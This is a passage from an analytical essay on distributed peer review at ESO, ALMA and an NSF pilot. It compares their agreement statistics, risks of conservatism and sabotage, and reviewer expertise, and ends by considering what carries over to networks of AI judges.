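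ESO adopted the method in 2022 for most proposals requesting under 16 hours. Jerabkova, Patat and colleagues (2025) report that these make up about half of all proposals but 20% of the observing time. The other early adopter was ALMA, a radio observatory in Chile. *Analysis of the ALMA Cycle 8 Distributed Peer Review Process* (Donovan Meyer, Corvillón and colleagues, 2022) reports that over 1,000 reviewers judged 1,497 proposals there in 2021. Since 2022, ALMA has used the method for everything except its largest programmes. Both observatories reject the proposals of applicants who don't complete their reviews, but their published accounts describe no bonus for agreement.

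| Use | Proposals | Judged per submission | Reward for agreement | Consistency with panels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSF pilot, 2013 | 131 | 7, ranked | Up to about two places | No published result |
| ESO trial, 2018 | 172 | 8, graded | None described | 37% of the top quarter in common before the panel met, 26% after |
| ESO, from 2022 | 344 to 451 per half-year | 10, graded | None described | Grades resembled those of panels before discussion |
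| ALMA, from 2021 | About 1,500 to 1,700 per year | 10, ranked | None described | Reviewers agreed with one another as often as panel members did before discussion |

The figures from regular use are weaker evidence than those from the trial, because applicants and panels judged different proposals. *The First Results of Distributed Peer Review at ESO Show Promising Outcomes* (Jerabkova, Patat and colleagues, 2023) compares how the two groups distributed their grades, which doesn't show whether they would have picked the same winners.

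In *Distributed Peer Review at ALMA*, Carpenter and Corvillón (2026) analysed more than 160,000 reviews from eight rounds of panel review and five of distributed review. When two applicants had ranked the same two proposals, they agreed on the order 56 to 57% of the time, compared with 50% for random rankings. This corresponds to a Kendall's tau of about 0.13. Panel members had agreed about as often before discussion, and 63 to 71% of the time afterwards. ALMA began hiding applicants' names when it introduced distributed review, so Carpenter and Corvillón can't separate the effects of the two changes.

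Reviewers' rankings varied widely. About 26% of proposals received first place from one reviewer and last place from another. Reviewers could read one another's comments and revise their rankings, but they changed only 6.5% of the ranks.

These rankings are much noisier than Merrifield and Saari assumed. In their simulation of 100 applicants, a competent referee could correctly order any two proposals more than ten places apart. On that assumption, $Q$ clearly separated competent referees from those who ranked at random or in reverse. With ballots as varied as ALMA's, the same test would probably penalise many honest reviewers.

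### Pressure towards safe proposals

Merrifield and Saari worried most that rewarding agreement would favour "conservative mediocrity". A reviewer might think a speculative proposal is the best of seven but expect the consensus to put it fifth. If the reviewer ranks it first, it is four places from its expected consensus rank and four other proposals are each one place from theirs, so $D$ rises by 8. Under NSF's formula, the reviewer's own proposal then loses a third of its maximum bonus. Merrifield and Saari suggest telling all applicants to favour exciting, speculative work, so that each expects the others to do so.

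ALMA's results provide little evidence about this danger, because ALMA doesn't appear to reward agreement. Carpenter and Corvillón compared the range of topics among the top 15% of proposals under panels and under distributed review. Under both systems, these proposals included 87% of the subject keywords that applicants had used. A computer analysis of the texts found that they covered 75% of topics under panels and 79% under distributed review. But a safe proposal and a risky one can have the same topic, and the researchers say their measures don't capture novelty or support for high-risk work.

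### Rivals marking each other down

Applicants gain if their close rivals do badly, and in experiments described earlier, people marked down rivals' work when a prize was at stake. NSF's bonus discourages this. Suppose a reviewer who would otherwise match the consensus moves the best of seven proposals to last place. That proposal is then six places out and the other six are each one place out, so $D$ is 12 and the reviewer loses half the bonus, which is worth about one average gap between neighbours. Pushing one rival below the reviewer's own proposal gains one place, so the loss and the gain roughly cancel.

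The bonus might deter a reviewer who buries a single rival, but the reviewer's score wouldn't be low enough to identify them. Merrifield and Saari suggest penalising scores below 0.3, and such a reviewer still has a $Q$ of 0.5. The cheats in their simulation reversed their whole ballots.

At ALMA, the size of the competition offers some protection against hostile ranking even without a bonus. Each reviewer ranks only ten of about 1,600 proposals, and so can't affect most rivals. Moving one of the ten from first to last place changes its average rank by 0.9. The typical spread of a proposal's ten ranks is 2.63, which implies a standard error of about 0.8 in that average, so one hostile ballot has roughly the same effect as chance. In an NSF group of 25, by contrast, each applicant ranked seven of 24 rivals, and so could affect a much larger share of them.

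The ESO and ALMA analyses don't test directly for sabotage. Widespread sabotage should have lowered agreement at ALMA below the level of the earlier panels, but agreement didn't fall below that level. A few reviewers targeting close rivals would be much harder to detect.

### Uneven expertise

Applicants include students, and many have to judge proposals outside their speciality. In ESO's trial, 91 of 147 respondents said they had struggled to evaluate such proposals or might have been unfair to them. Both observatories try to match reviewers with familiar topics. In ESO's second round, 1% of assignments paired a reviewer with a proposal that shared none of the reviewer's keywords, compared with 49% under random assignment.

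At ALMA, seniority made almost no difference to agreement, which ranged from 55.7% to 56.9% across all combinations of career stages. In 2025, reviewers rated one another's written comments without seeing who wrote them. They rated 54% as high quality, 36% as adequate and 10% as low quality, and these ratings hardly varied with the writer's seniority or stated expertise. In ESO's trial, students rarely wrote very helpful comments, but in later rounds applicants often rated students' comments among the most useful.

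This is reassuring about effort and clarity, but less so about judgement. A well-written comment can support a poor ranking, and a student and a professor who agree 56% of the time may both be wrong on many of the pairs. Carpenter and Corvillón didn't examine whether highly ranked proposals led to better science, so their data can't be used to tell how accurate any group was.

### What carries over to AI judges

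This division of work carries over well to AI networks. Each submission comes with its own reviewers, so no judge's load grows with the number of entries, and reviewers do their reviews because their submission could be rejected if they don't. AI networks could also copy the box on Gemini's review form for reporting a fatal flaw, since a ranking can't record one, as the first section explained. Merrifield and Saari suggest a similar safeguard, in which experts check only the winning proposals for serious problems.

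Having to judge other entries discourages careless submissions less when the applicants are AI systems. An astronomer who submits three proposals has to read about thirty from other applicants, while the operator of an AI worker pays only for the extra computation. The operator can also register more workers under false identities, whereas an astronomer applies under a name that colleagues know.

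Human reviewers also have reputations to protect. Merrifield and Saari note that panel members don't want to look ill-informed in front of their peers. Distributed review weakens this pressure because reviewers work alone, and Carpenter and Corvillón think the lack of discussion may encourage careless reviews. An AI judge has no career to protect, so its operator has to check its work another way.

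The greatest difference is in how errors combine. Suppose ALMA's proposals have a true order, and reviewers make independent errors at the same rate. If each reviewer orders about 68% of pairs correctly, two reviewers agree 56.5% of the time, since $0.68^2 + 0.32^2 \approx 0.565$. If ten such reviewers compared the same two proposals, the majority would be right about 87% of the time, with ties settled by a coin toss. The real figure is probably lower, because astronomers trained in different places still share some tastes. Ten copies of one model that always made the same errors would agree on every pair but be right only 68% of the time.
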